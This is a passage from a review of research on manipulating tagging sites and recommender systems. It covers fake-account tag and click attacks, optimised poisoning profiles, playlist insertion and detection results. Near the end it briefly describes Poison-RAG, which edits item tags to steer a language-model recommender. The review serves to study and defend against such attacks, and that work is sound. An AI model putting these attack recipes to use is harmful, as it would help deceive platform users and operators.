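They also tested a trusted moderator, who checks 5% of the documents and removes every tag by any user who tagged one of them wrongly. This nearly halved the SpamFactor of Boolean search. A bad user with ten wrong tags on random documents has a $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, chance of being caught. With fifty tags the chance is 92%, which explains why the moderator helped more as users tagged more. The simulated honest users never made mistakes, so the rule removed only bad users' tags. On a real site it would also remove the tags of careless honest users.

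In a further test, some tags were four times as common as others. Bad users who copied honest users' preference for common tags did no more damage than users who tagged carelessly. Visitors who searched for random words, as newcomers might, got more spam than those who searched for popular tags.

Koutrika and colleagues say their model can't predict how any particular site would perform. They suggest reading the results as an upper bound on disruption, since right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart on a real site. That reading seems too optimistic, because most of the simulated attackers tagged at random, while a real attacker has a product to promote.

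### Attacks on data from Delicious and BibSonomy

Mobasher and Burke, who had studied fake ratings, also co-wrote *Evaluating the Impact of Attacks in Collaborative Tagging Environments* (Ramezani, Sandvig and colleagues, 2009). Ramezani's 2011 thesis explains their approach in full and describes four types of attack besides overload and piggyback.

| Attack | The visitor starts from | The attacker promotes | What the fake accounts do |
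|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | A tag | An item | Attach the tag to the item |
| Piggyback | An item | Another item | Make the two items' tags alike |
| Coattail | An item | A tag | Attach the tag to the visitor's item |
| Co-occurrence | A tag | Another tag | Attach both tags to the same items |
| Mole | A user | An item or tag | Pose as an expert, then add the target |
| Pivot point | An item or tag | A user | Tag things that the audience looks at, so that people find the account |

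Ramezani tested overload, piggyback and co-occurrence attacks on data from two real sites. The Delicious sample had 7,665 users, 15,612 items and about 2.8 million tag assignments. The sample from BibSonomy, a site for bookmarks and scientific articles, had 402 users, 2,014 items and about 54,000 tag assignments. Both samples excluded the rarest users, items and tags, so every Delicious item had at least twenty users and every BibSonomy item at least five. The experiments therefore don't cover an attacker's new product, which would start with no users.

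Ramezani split the items into a popular group and a larger, less popular one. In Delicious, items in the popular group had 337 users on average and those in the other group had 42. In BibSonomy the averages were 27 and 7.

Rank improvement and the hit ratio in the top ten both describe what a visitor sees. Rank improvement is $1/r'-1/r$, where $r$ and $r'$ are the target's positions before and after the attack, so a move from 20th to 10th place counts for far more than one from 120th to 110th.

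A third measure, adapted PageRank, describes the target's standing on the whole site. Google's original PageRank scores a web page by the scores of the pages that link to it. In the adapted version every user, item and tag is a node, and nodes are linked when they appear together in a tag assignment. The scores $x$ satisfy

$$x = d\,W x+(1-d)\,v$$

where $W$ contains the links, scaled so that each node passes on all of its score, and $v$ is a list of preferences. Ramezani set $d=1$ except for focused attacks. With $d=1$ and links of equal weight in both directions, a standard result about random walks applies, and each node's score is proportional to the total weight of its links. That total is twice the number of tag assignments that include the node, so this elaborate measure amounts to a count of tag assignments.

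### Why ten accounts sufficed on one site

In the popular version of the overload attack, each fake account attached one of the site's fifty most popular tags to the target. Searches used occurrence-based ranking. Popular items in Delicious reached the top ten after small attacks, because most already had popular tags and needed only a few more users to apply them. Less popular items reached the top ten only when Ramezani added many accounts, because these items had to overtake others that hundreds of people had given the tag.

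In BibSonomy, about ten fake accounts put either kind of item into the top ten, because the leading items there had far fewer users than those in Delicious. Ten accounts are 2.5% of BibSonomy's 402 users, and the same share in Delicious would be about 190 accounts, so giving the size of an attack as a percentage hides how few accounts are needed on a small site.

Using more tags per account worked about as well as adding accounts. In BibSonomy, fifty accounts with two popular tags each had about the same effect on adapted PageRank as a hundred accounts with one. Both attacks add a hundred tag assignments to the target, so a measure that counts assignments treats them the same. In a search for "design", however, fifty accounts give the target only fifty more users with that tag, no matter how many other tags they add. The extra tags let the target appear in more searches but don't raise its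 rank in any one of them.

Focused attacks use a tag that interests a particular group. In an attack on "projektmanagement", a less common tag in the data, the target replaced the site of a project-management program as the item most strongly linked to the tag. Even very small attacks moved targets to first place. The PageRank figures for these attacks may exaggerate the group's focus because of how Ramezani set $d$. Ramezani chose 0.15 because a user's favourite tag makes up about 15% of the average profile, but a low $d$ in the formula gives most of the weight, here 85%, to the preferences. The hit ratio, which doesn't depend on $d$, showed the same pattern.

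Ramezani concludes that tagging systems tolerate attacks by up to about 1% of their users, or 0.1% if the attack is focused. In Delicious, these limits are about 77 and 8 accounts. In BibSonomy, 1% is four accounts and 0.1% is less than one, so the 0.1% limit can't apply to a site of that size. The 1% also isn't comparable to the 2% from Koutrika and colleagues, because their bad users mostly acted at random, while all of Ramezani's accounts promoted the same target.

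According to the blog post *Attacking tagging systems* (2008), an earlier paper by Ramezani, Sandvig, Bhaumik and Mobasher described attacks that used as few as 0.03% of a site's accounts. That paper found that rarely tagged web addresses were vulnerable to popular and focused overload attacks and to piggyback attacks. The thesis confirms this for BibSonomy and for focused attacks, but not for popular overload attacks in Delicious.

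### Piggyback and co-occurrence attacks

Piggyback attacks easily put the target item on a popular item's list of ten similar items in BibSonomy, but barely worked in Delicious. Ramezani measured the cosine between the two items' tag counts. When the attack copied the popular item's tags, the cosine jumped after a few accounts and then leveled off at around 0.8. When the attack attached random tags to both items, the cosine rose slowly but kept growing.

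A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that users have given the popular item three tags 100, 50 and 10 times. Fake accounts that copy all three equally give the target counts in the ratio 1:1:1, so the cosine is

$$\frac{100+50+10}{\sqrt3\,\sqrt{100^2+50^2+10^2}}\approx 0.82$$

however many accounts there are. An attacker would have to copy the proportions as well to get closer to 1. Now suppose instead that $k$ accounts attach one made-up word to both items, and that the target has no other tags. The cosine becomes $k/\sqrt{12{,}600+k^2}$, which is only 0.09 for ten accounts and passes 0.82 after about 160. If each account used a different random word, the cosine would rise far more slowly.

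On Delicious, enough genuine items had tag patterns close to the popular item's to keep a promoted item with a cosine similarity of 0.8 out of the top ten. BibSonomy had fewer such items, so the same similarity was enough to reach the top ten there, and the hit ratio reached 1 after small attacks.

The co-occurrence attack targeted a tag, as a company might do to get its brand name listed beside "coffee". In BibSonomy, ten accounts were enough to make the target tag the most similar tag to a popular one. Tagging more items with the target raised its PageRank, but adding more popular tags to each profile didn't. This also follows from counting tag assignments, since the target gains one for each item tagged with it and none for the other tags on that item.

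Which attack worked best sometimes depended on the measure. For popular targets in Delicious, the co-occurrence attack raised PageRank most but had little effect on the list of related tags that visitors saw. Ramezani found that fairly small overload attacks could change what Delicious users saw, and judged them easier than piggyback attacks on large sites. Overload attacks also require less knowledge, because an attacker can read the popular tags off the site.

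### Personal recommendations from tags

Pitsilis and colleagues studied recommendations for individual users rather than search. They took random sets of 3,000 Delicious users with about 73,000 posts, where a post is the set of tags that one user gives one item. They represented each tag by its published word2vec vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. They averaged the vectors of a user's tags to describe the user, did the same for each item, and recommended the fifteen items whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the user's.

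The fake posts followed the attack descriptions of Ramezani and colleagues. The overload attack used tags from the 75 most popular in the data, and the piggyback attack used tags from the 100 most-tagged items. Attack size, the number of fake posts as a share of genuine ones, ranged from 0.1% to 10%, or about 73 to 7,300 posts.

With no defence, the affected population ranged from 30.5 to 33.5 in the overload attack and from 25.9 to 33 in the piggyback attack. Pitsilis and colleagues give no unit for these figures. They define the measure as a number of users, which would be about 1% of the 3,000 users, but they also refer to a "significant population of users", which fits a percentage better. If the figures are percentages, about a quarter to a third of the users were affected.

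The study concludes that the overload attack had more impact than the piggyback attack, but it measured the two differently. It counted a user as affected by the overload attack if the bogus item appeared in her top fifteen, and by the piggyback attack if the bogus item ranked above the popular item it imitated.

Attack size made little difference, even though the largest attack had a hundred times as many fake posts as the smallest. Averaging is a likely reason, because once a few posts have given the bogus item a mix of popular tags, more posts with a similar mix leave its average almost unchanged. If so, a system that counts tags would respond quite differently to a hundredfold increase.

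### Why high detection scores prove little

Pitsilis and colleagues then trained three classifiers to remove the fake posts. The first, naive Bayes, is a common method for filtering email spam and estimates from a post's tags how likely it is to be fake. The second, a support vector machine, looks for a boundary between fake and genuine posts, and the third was a neural network. The researchers report F-scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged posts that are fake) and recall (the share of fake posts that are flagged) into one number with a maximum of 1.

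| Attack | Posts scored | Support vector machine | Naive Bayes | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | All | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Overload | Fake only | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Piggyback | All | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Piggyback | Fake only | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The neural network had the highest scores, but the test was easy because the same method produced the fake posts for both training and testing. A classifier that learned to flag posts made up entirely of popular tags would do well on this test, but a real attacker could defeat it by mixing in some rare tags.

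Precision depends on how common fake posts are, although Pitsilis and colleagues treat the F-score as independent of the attack's size. Their training data contained 30 fake posts for every 100 genuine ones. If the neural network's precision and recall were both 0.91 at that ratio, it would wrongly flag about 2.7% of genuine posts. In the smallest attack, it would catch about 66 of the 73 fake posts and delete about 2,000 genuine ones.

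The recommendations are a better test of the defences than the classification scores, which were a poor guide to them. The support vector machine had an F-score of 0.93 for fake piggyback posts, yet the bogus item still ranked above the popular one on average, and Pitsilis and colleagues judged that the classifier gave no benefit over having no defence. A few undetected posts may be enough to set the item's average, which would explain this result. The neural network was the most consistent defence, though not the best in every case.

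### Learning whom to trust

Instead of deleting fake tags, a system can give some users' tags more influence, as the coincidence factor does. *Sitab* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2011) ranked search results by users' implicit tagging behaviour. *Resisting Tag Spam by Leveraging Implicit User Behaviors* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2016) went further and tried to prove a limit on the harm attackers can do.

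Zhai and colleagues began with a pattern in data from Delicious and CiteULike, a site for research papers. Small groups of users, who may not know each other, tag the same items in nearly the same way and produce a large share of the correct tags. In Delicious, 54 of these groups, which the paper calls similarity cliques, supplied 70% of the correct tags and about 20% of the incorrect ones.

Their system, SRaaS, keeps a separate list of reputation scores for every user. It works roughly as follows.

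1. Alice searches for a tag. If some results come from people with high enough scores on her list, she sees only those. Otherwise she sees the results in random order, minus those from users whose tags have misled her friends.
2. She opens an item and tags it herself. SRaaS compares her tags with the word she searched for, using a measure of similar meaning. It doesn't ask her for a verdict.
3. If the words are close, SRaaS multiplies the scores of the people who had tagged the item, and those of similar users, by a number above 1. If they are far apart, it cuts the scores of the people who had tagged it.
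4. Users earn nothing for a correct tag on an item that already has a high score. Attackers therefore can't build up trust cheaply by agreeing with what everyone knows.

Because each list is personal, an attacker who fools one user gains nothing with the others. Zhai and colleagues prove a bound on Alice's expected loss $L$, the number of unwanted items she will ever open:

$$L\le\frac{1+2\gamma}{\gamma\,\xi}\,M$$

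Here $M$ is the number of cliques, $\xi$ is the share of correct tags that they supply, and $\gamma$ is the share of search results that are correct. The bound is meant to hold whatever the attackers do and however many there are.

This final formula omits a factor that appears in an earlier step of the proof, the number of useful discoveries a clique needs before its members' tags count as trusted. That number grows with the logarithm of the total number of accounts, and it equals 15 with the suggested settings and 32,000 accounts. With half of all results correct, $M=54$ and $\xi=0.7$, the printed formula allows about 309 unwanted items in a lifetime, and including the factor raises this to about 4,600. Attackers can therefore weaken the guarantee by registering more accounts, although doubling the total adds at most one required discovery per clique.

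The simulations were more encouraging than the bound. Zhai and colleagues used BibSonomy data in which people had labelled about 10,000 users as honest and 22,000 as spammers. They simulated fifty rounds of searching and tagging, with attackers who worked alone, colluded, or first earned trust with correct tags. In the heavier attacks, each attacker added 100 to 500 misleading tags to every item used in a round. SRaaS users got nearly spam-free results after about 15 searches, while the four rival methods still returned spam after 50.

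The comparison also tested the same attacks on several ways of ranking tag data, and showed that an attack that works on one can fail on another. At the lighter attack level, the coincidence method coped well with attackers who worked alone but badly with colluders, as Koutrika and colleagues had found on their artificial site. Boolean search suffered less from collusion than the coincidence and occurrence methods because it picks results at random, so colluders gain nothing by piling tags onto one item.

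The evidence for SRaaS depends on some favorable assumptions. The simulated honest users tagged every item they opened, always correctly, so the system had feedback each time. Most real visitors probably open many items without tagging them. The network of friends, which helped new users avoid spam from the start, was also simulated. Without this network, SRaaS still reduced spam but took longer, about twelve rounds when lighter attackers worked alone.

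### Counting tags and predicting ratings

None of these studies tested its fake accounts on a recommender that predicts ratings. Koutrika, Zhai and their colleagues tested tag search. Ramezani tested tag search and lists of similar items or tags, and Pitsilis and colleagues tested recommendations based on the similarity between a user's tags and an item's. The hit ratios and SpamFactors from these studies are therefore direct evidence only about tagging systems.

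Zhai and colleagues distinguish tags from votes on an item's quality, but they borrowed ideas for their defence from theoretical work on recommenders, including weighting users by their record.

Attacks on tag systems and rating systems differ in which items are easiest to promote. In Delicious, the popular overload attack worked best on items that were already popular, because each extra user adds one to a count and those items were already near the top. Rating systems average ratings instead, so fake ratings have the least effect on items that already have many genuine ones, and the Delicious results would be a poor guide to choosing targets on a rating site.

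The profiles in all of these experiments followed fixed recipes, such as one popular tag per account. A more recent study, *Poison-RAG* (Nazary, 2025), searched for effective tags instead. It altered the tags of films in MovieLens data to attack a recommender that retrieves written descriptions of items and passes them to a language model. To promote obscure films and demote popular ones, the method chose tags that would change the recommendations and still suit the film. The attacker needs no fake accounts because he can edit the catalogue, as a seller describing his own products can. Limits on new accounts and defences that learn which users to trust would therefore not stop this attack.

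## Simulated attacks on clicks, views and purchases

The DePaul group that designed the segment attack on ratings soon tried similar ideas on browsing records. In 2007, Bhaumik, Burke and Mobasher studied "crawling attacks", in which an attacker feeds false navigation records to a website that learns from visitors' paths which pages to recommend. They found that such sites use different algorithms from rating-based recommenders but are open to similar manipulation. This is strategy transfer, since the attacker used fake page visits in place of fake ratings. Most later work replaces the fixed attack pattern with an algorithm that decides what each fake account should click.

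### Choosing the clicks by optimisation

An attack on a table of ones and zeros adds a row for each fake account, with a 1 for each item the account has clicked. In Lam and Riedl's random attack, adapted to clicks, each fake account clicks the target and some random items. A better attack would choose the other items so that the recommender, after training on the clicks, ranks the target higher for genuine users.

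Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, wrote this down as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\hat X}\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\big[\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(X;\theta)+\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\hat X;\theta)\big]$$

$X$ is the genuine table, $\hat X$ holds the fake rows, and $\theta$ stands for everything the recommender learns, such as its user and item vectors. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training on genuine and fake rows together. The outer problem looks for the fake rows that leave the trained system in the state the attacker wants. To promote a target item $t$, Tang and colleagues used

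$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_u\log\frac{e^{s_{u,t}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{u,i}}}$$

where $s_{u,i}$ is the relevance score of item $i$ for genuine user $u$. The fraction approaches 1 when the target outscores everything else for that user, so a small loss means a high place on many lists. Hit ratio would be the more natural goal, but it changes only when the target enters or leaves a list, and so it gives no sign of whether a small adjustment helped.

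Tang and colleagues could not try every set of fake clicks, because their main experiment had 131 fake accounts and about 14,000 items, which makes 1.8 million cells and $2^{1.8\text{ million}}$ ways to fill them. Instead, they calculated how the loss would respond to a small change in each cell, moved all the cells accordingly, and rounded each one back to 0 or 1. Then they retrained the recommender on the new table and repeated these steps.

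The attacker cannot access the real recommender, so they repeatedly train a surrogate model instead. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows some or all of the real system's training data, pointing out that Amazon reviews and Twitter follows are public. That argument is weaker for clicks, views and purchases, which sites seldom publish. *On the feasibility of crawling based attacks against recommender systems* (where "crawling" means collecting public data) criticises most of the literature for assuming easy access to the full rating table, which attackers never have in practice. In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) built a surrogate to estimate which items the real system has learned to treat as similar, then used it to design fake profiles.

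### Following a fake click through training

It is hard to calculate how a fake click changes the loss. In matrix factorisation, the target's score for a genuine user is $x_u\cdot y_t$. Fake clicks do not appear in this formula and affect the score only by changing the vectors during training.

A single training step shows how. Let $x_v$ be the vector of a fake account $v$, let $\hat p_{v,t}$ be 1 if that account clicked the target and 0 if not, and let $\eta$ be the size of the step. Leaving aside the penalty on large vectors and the extra weight that these models give to ones, gradient descent on the squared error changes the target's vector to

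$$y_t+2\eta\,(\hat p_{v,t}-x_v\cdot y_t)\,x_v$$

The fake click therefore changes the target's score for user $u$ by $2\eta\,(x_u\cdot x_v)$, which is a gain only if the fake account's vector $x_v$ points in roughly the same direction as the genuine user's vector $x_u$. Filler clicks on items that $u$ and similar users like pull $x_v$ towards those users' vectors. The attack needs at least two training steps, because the fillers must shape $x_v$ before $x_v$ can pull the target.

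Tang and colleagues split the response of the loss into two terms:

$$\nabla_{\hat X}\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\hat X}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\hat X}$$

The first term treats the trained parameters as fixed, and the second accounts for how the fake clicks change them. They criticize four earlier studies, including the graph-based attack of 2018 and the influence-function attack of 2020, for keeping the first term and ignoring the second.

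The omission is serious for matrix factorisation. The shortcut that Tang and colleagues describe lets the item scores change in response to the fake clicks but holds all the user vectors constant. A filler click can then change only the filler item's own scores. The calculation leaves out the click's effect on the fake account's vector, which is the reason for adding the click.

The exact calculation takes a lot of memory and computing time because the attacker has to keep a copy of the model from every training step and work backwards through all of them. As a compromise, the attacker can work back through only the last few steps. Tang and colleagues tried this on an artificial dataset with 900 genuine users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, training the surrogate for 100 steps. Working back through all 100 steps put the target in the top ten for 56.8% of genuine users, compared with 36.8% when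 working back through only five. Because one account in ten was fake, these figures are useful for comparing methods but are a poor guide to the damage on a real site.

### A test on check-ins

The main experiment used check-ins from Gowalla, a service where users recorded the places they visited. After removing people and venues with fewer than 15 check-ins, Tang and colleagues had about 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. They added 131 fake accounts, 1% of the number of real users, to promote five venues together, and counted a hit if any of the five appeared in a user's top 50 recommendations. The table shows the results when the attacked system used matrix factorisation, the same type of model as the surrogate. The last column gives the change as a number of users.

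| Popularity of the five targets | Hit ratio before | Hit ratio after | Extra users reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of venues | 10.1% | 14.1% | about 510 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 3.5% | 5.9% | about 320 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 0.7% | 2.9% | about 280 |
| Bottom half | 0.05% | 1.8% | about 230 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that obscure items are harder to promote, which is true when measured in extra users. But the least popular half of items had by far the largest relative gain, with a hit ratio about 37 times as high as before. A large multiple may therefore describe an item that almost nobody saw before the attack. For instance, *Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations* reports that a tiny number of fake users got the target recommended thousands of times as often as before, which is hard to judge without the starting figure.

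The experiment only partly supports the criticism of the shortcut. Fake profiles designed with the shortcut for matrix factorisation did much worse in most cases than those designed by working back through 10% of the training steps. The two surrogates also differed in how they trained, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also built a surrogate from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each item's column of clicks and then reconstructs it. Fake clicks are part of this network's input, so the first term is no longer zero. On most systems, profiles designed with the first term alone did about as well as those designed with the extra calculation, or better. Even on the artificial data, the exact calculation was not the best one for the autoencoder. Tang and colleagues suspect that a little noise helps the search escape poor solutions.

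Tang and colleagues also tried the random attack, which worked on some recommenders and not on others. Its accounts were easier to spot because they chose venues without regard to popularity, while the optimised accounts chose popular and obscure venues in nearly the same proportions as genuine users. The optimised accounts blended in with genuine users in the vectors of the matrix factorisation model they were designed against, but looked suspicious in those of a different neural network. Tang and colleagues also reused the optimised profiles on five other algorithms, with uneven results.

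### Learning from the system's responses

Retraining a surrogate after every adjustment is slow. Influence functions avoid it by estimating what a new record would do to a model that has already finished training. At that point the slopes of the loss for all the records cancel out. Adding a record $z$ with loss $\ell$ upsets the balance, and the parameters shift by approximately

$$\Delta\theta\approx-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

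where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying $\Delta\theta$ by the slope of the target's score gives the expected change in that score. The estimate is good for a small change to a model that has settled, and less good for a large batch of fake records or a neural network that stopped training early.

*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) combines this estimate with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The attacking program trains on a simulated recommender, using the influence function instead of retraining the simulated recommender. The attacker then adds the fake profiles to the real target. The method beat the existing attacks it was compared with on two datasets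 and four recommendation models.

Other attackers learn from the target system itself. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) treats building a fake profile as a series of decisions. The program picks the items a fake account will interact with one at a time, injects the finished profiles, and receives a reward for success that an outsider can observe. Choosing from thousands of items at every step makes learning slow, so *PoisonRec* arranges the items in a binary tree. In a plain binary tree, reaching any one of 14,000 items takes only about 14 two-way choices. *PoisonRec* reports that the attack performed well across eight widely used algorithms and four real-world datasets with very limited knowledge.

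An outsider can get the reward by looking at what the site recommends to accounts he controls. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of attacks and defences, calls these accounts "spy users". It also notes that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and can be unstable. The design in *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022) shows why. The program generates a batch of fake profiles, injects them together and receives one reward for all of them. With 50 profiles of 30 clicks each, it has a single number for judging 1,500 choices. Because this is so little evidence, the method limits how much one round can change the probability of any choice.

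Failed rounds use only computing time in a simulation, but on a real site every round would leave fake records behind, and the attacker would have to wait until the site had trained on them before learning anything. An experiment that gives the program many rounds therefore makes the attack look easier than it would be, even if the final number of fake accounts is small.

### Choosing where in a sequence the item goes

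A recommender that predicts a user's next action learns from the order of past actions as well as the actions themselves. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested how much order alone can affect recommendations. In its scenario, fans of a little-known musician use no fake accounts. Each fan adds a single song of hers to a playlist they already own, choosing only where to put it.

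To continue a playlist, the recommender turns the songs so far into a vector and recommends the $K$ songs whose vectors match it best. Training raises the match between a playlist's opening and the songs that follow it, so a song's position determines which openings it becomes associated with. Fans who add the song at random positions in their playlists may raise its score slightly for many openings without getting it into the top $K$ for any of them.

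Baumann and Mendler-Dünner devised two ways round this.

- **Cluster targeting.** The fans count the songs in their own playlists, find the most frequent one and insert the target directly before it wherever it occurs. They repeat this with the next most frequent song in the playlists that remain. Their efforts then fall on a few groups of similar openings.
- **Rare-song targeting.** Each fan finds the least common song in her playlist, judged over the whole platform, and inserts the target directly after it. Close to half of all the songs in the data occur only once. Few other playlists show the recommender what should follow such a song, so a single insertion may be enough.

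They tested these on a million playlists that Spotify users in the United States created between 2010 and 2017, and trained a model that the streaming service Deezer had developed and deployed. They measured success by amplification, which is the share of test playlists for which the system recommends the song divided by the share of training playlists that the fans altered. A value of 1 means that the two shares are equal. The last column of the table multiplies the amplification of rare-song targeting by the share of playlists altered.

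| Playlists altered | Always at position 7 | Random position | After the rarest song | Test playlists that got the song (rarest-song method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 0.02 | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 0.07 | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Every fixed position near the start was as useless as position 7. With 200 playlists, the random method also got no recommendations, while rare-song targeting got the song recommended for about 46 of the 10,000 test playlists. The greatest amplification was about 25, and a song that naturally occurred as often would on average have got a fortieth as many recommendations. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner give inconsistent figures for the number of playlists this took, 60 in one place and 0.025%, or about 250, in another. Cluster targeting started to work at about 0.1%. At 2% its amplification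 was about 10, which means that the song reached roughly a fifth of the test playlists.

To target rare songs, fans need to know which songs are rare, but they can't see the platform's data. The researchers therefore replaced the true counts with the stream counts Spotify displayed in 2024, at least seven years after users made the playlists. A group with 1% of the playlists still got over 85% of the amplification that true counts would have given, and a group with 0.1% got about half. The method also stayed effective when they changed the model's settings, but it weakened when they stopped training early, because it needs the model to have learned the patterns in the data well.

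Other listeners lost little. Even when more than 3% of playlists were altered, fewer than 15% of the promoted song's appearances displaced a song the listener would have wanted. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner present the method as a way for fans to help overlooked musicians, but acknowledge that one person with many playlists could use it just as well. A site would have trouble detecting either use, since the accounts can be genuine and each playlist barely changes.

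### Trigger items and very small budgets

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use ordinary fake profiles and a similarly small share of accounts. They report effects with 0.05% of a site's users, and say that earlier attacks needed at least 1%. The attack first promotes a "trigger item", which is easier to promote than the target, and ties the target to it.

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the part of the site's data that he has.
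2. He runs one round of optimisation for each candidate item, as though he wanted to promote that item, and records how far the loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger.
3. He creates fake profiles with randomly chosen items and adds both the trigger and the target to each.
4. He improves the profiles by the two-level method of Tang and colleagues, except that the loss is now an average of the loss for the target and the loss for the trigger. After each round he restores the trigger and the target to any profile that has lost them.

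Step 3 resembles the tag overlap attack and the bandwagon attack on ratings, but Mao and colleagues add a way to choose the partner. They pick the item that responds best to optimisation. With that partner, ten fake accounts got the target into the top 20 of 1.14% of the intended audience, compared with 0.53% when the partner was the item that already ranked much better with that audience than with everyone else. Testing all 20,679 items in one dataset took over three hours, but testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect.

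The attacker doesn't know the site's algorithm or have all its data, but he has some data from the same platform or a closely related one. In the experiments, he had data on half of the users. He can open accounts numbering up to 0.1% of the user base and make them click or buy. Mao and colleagues leave out the price of the accounts, checks on the timing of their activity and any fraud detection by the site. They say their results describe a risk under these conditions, not a complete attack on a working platform. They also expect the attack to be weaker if the attacker only has data from an unrelated site.

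They ran it on four datasets and compared it with the attack of Tang and colleagues. The table shows top-20 hit ratios on Amazon book data, with matrix factorisation as both the surrogate and the target system. The budgets are percentages of the attacker's half of the users, so 0.1% means ten accounts and 0.05% means five.

| Intended audience | Fake accounts | Tang and colleagues | Trigger item |
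|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 10 | 0% | 1.14% |
| Similar users | 5 | 0% | 0.38% |
| Random users | 10 | 0% | 0.40% |
| Random users | 5 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Random users, with error margins | 10 | 0.31% ± 0.03 | 0.74% ± 0.07 |
| Random users, with error margins | 5 | 0.15% ± 0.03 | 0.19% ± 0.05 |

The 1.14% and 0.38% in the first two rows are exactly what 12 and 4 users in a group of 1,050 would give, and a tenth of the users in the attacker's half is about 1,100. If the group has about 1,050 users, the headline result at 0.05% represents only four users.

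The last two rows come from a separate experiment on detection, with the same dataset, recommender and type of audience as the two rows above them. All the figures are higher, and the older attack no longer fails, possibly because of the choice of target items. With ten accounts, the trigger item still more than doubles the hit ratio, a difference well beyond the error margins. With five accounts, its advantage is about 0.03 points, which is less than its error margin. A five-account variant in which only about 70% of the fake profiles (three or four) contained both items did better, at 0.27% ± 0.05. The evidence for an effect is therefore fairly good with ten accounts (0.1%) and thin with five (0.05%).

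On MovieLens, an attack budget of 0.05% is one fake account. Mao and colleagues report that this account raised the target's hit ratio on a neural recommender from 7.04% to 7.25%. But in their results for the 0.1% budget, they give 6.41% for the same recommender with no attack. The attacker's budget can't affect an unattacked system, so chance alone appears to move the hit ratio by about 0.6 percentage points, three times the claimed effect.

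The 1% budget that these attacks were meant to beat is customary, not a proven minimum. Tang and colleagues fixed it in advance, an earlier study of tags had reported attacks with 0.03% of a site's accounts, and the playlist method worked at 0.02%. The size of the target's existing audience seems to matter more than the percentage. The Amazon book data has 172,066 records for 20,679 books, or about eight per book, so five fake accounts add 60% to the audience of an average book. The MovieLens data has about 233 records per film, and one more makes no visible difference. On a platform with a million users, 0.05% would be 500 accounts. Whether that is more or fewer than an attack needs would depend on how many people use the items that the target has to overtake. None of these experiments tested this at that scale.

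Mao and colleagues also tested whether a site could detect the fake profiles. They used the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake profile a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. A published detector never scored above 0.22, which means it consistently rated fake profiles as less suspicious than genuine ones. They describe this AUC as extremely low, but an operator who noticed the pattern could reverse the suspicion scores and get at least 0.78. A simple detector that looked for unusual pairs of items scored 0.72 against ten accounts that all contained the trigger and the target. When only 30% of the accounts contained both, it scored 0.61, about the same as against the older attack, and the hit ratio fell from 0.74% to 0.40%.

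*AlignPoison* (2026) attacks generative recommenders, which produce the next item much as a language model produces the next word. The attacker submits each catalogue item to the site's public interface and uses the responses to assemble short candidate sequences of items. He then submits those sequences and keeps the ones that make the system recommend his trigger item. The fake histories start with these sequences. Higher-scoring sequences are used more often, but a term in the formula keeps the attacker from relying on only a few. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026), a program trained by reinforcement learning on a surrogate picks the items for each fake profile, and a second one picks the account's stated gender. A table of ones and zeros that records only interactions can't include gender, but a site that asks its users for personal details may learn from them.

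### What each 1 records

These experiments all use tables or sequences without star values, but some of the data began as star ratings. Gowalla's check-ins at venues and Spotify's playlists record behaviour, although adding a song to a playlist is more deliberate than playing it. The Amazon data consists of reviews with ratings, and MovieLens consists of star ratings, so a 1 in those tables means that somebody rated the item. Mao and colleagues describe their fourth dataset, from the games shop Steam, as a mixture of purchases, playing time, reviews and ratings.

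Binarised ratings differ from clicks in ways that affect an attack. People review only a few of the things they look at, so rating data is sparser than click data from the same shop would be. An item with eight reviews may have had thousands of views, and five fake accounts that seem influential in the review data might have little effect among the views. Each user also rates an item only once, so an attacker cannot give an action more weight by repeating it. Unless the researcher discards low ratings, a 1 in the binarised data may stand for a bad review. The results on Amazon and MovieLens data are therefore weaker evidence about clicks than the results on Gowalla are about check-ins.

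These results also provide no evidence about rating-based recommenders. The MovieLens data were originally star ratings, but the recommenders in *IndirectAD* received only 1s and produced ranked lists. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested their fake profiles on a system that predicts ratings. Such a test would have required them to choose a star rating for each fake click, which their optimisation did not involve.

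## Experiments that move an attack from one system or data type to another

Researchers can test whether an attack transfers between algorithms by adding the same fake profiles to the training data of two different recommenders. The attack's effect on the second recommender ranges from much weaker to stronger than on the first. Tests that also change the type of data are rarer, and one of the most informative was probably unintended.

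### The same profiles on a different algorithm

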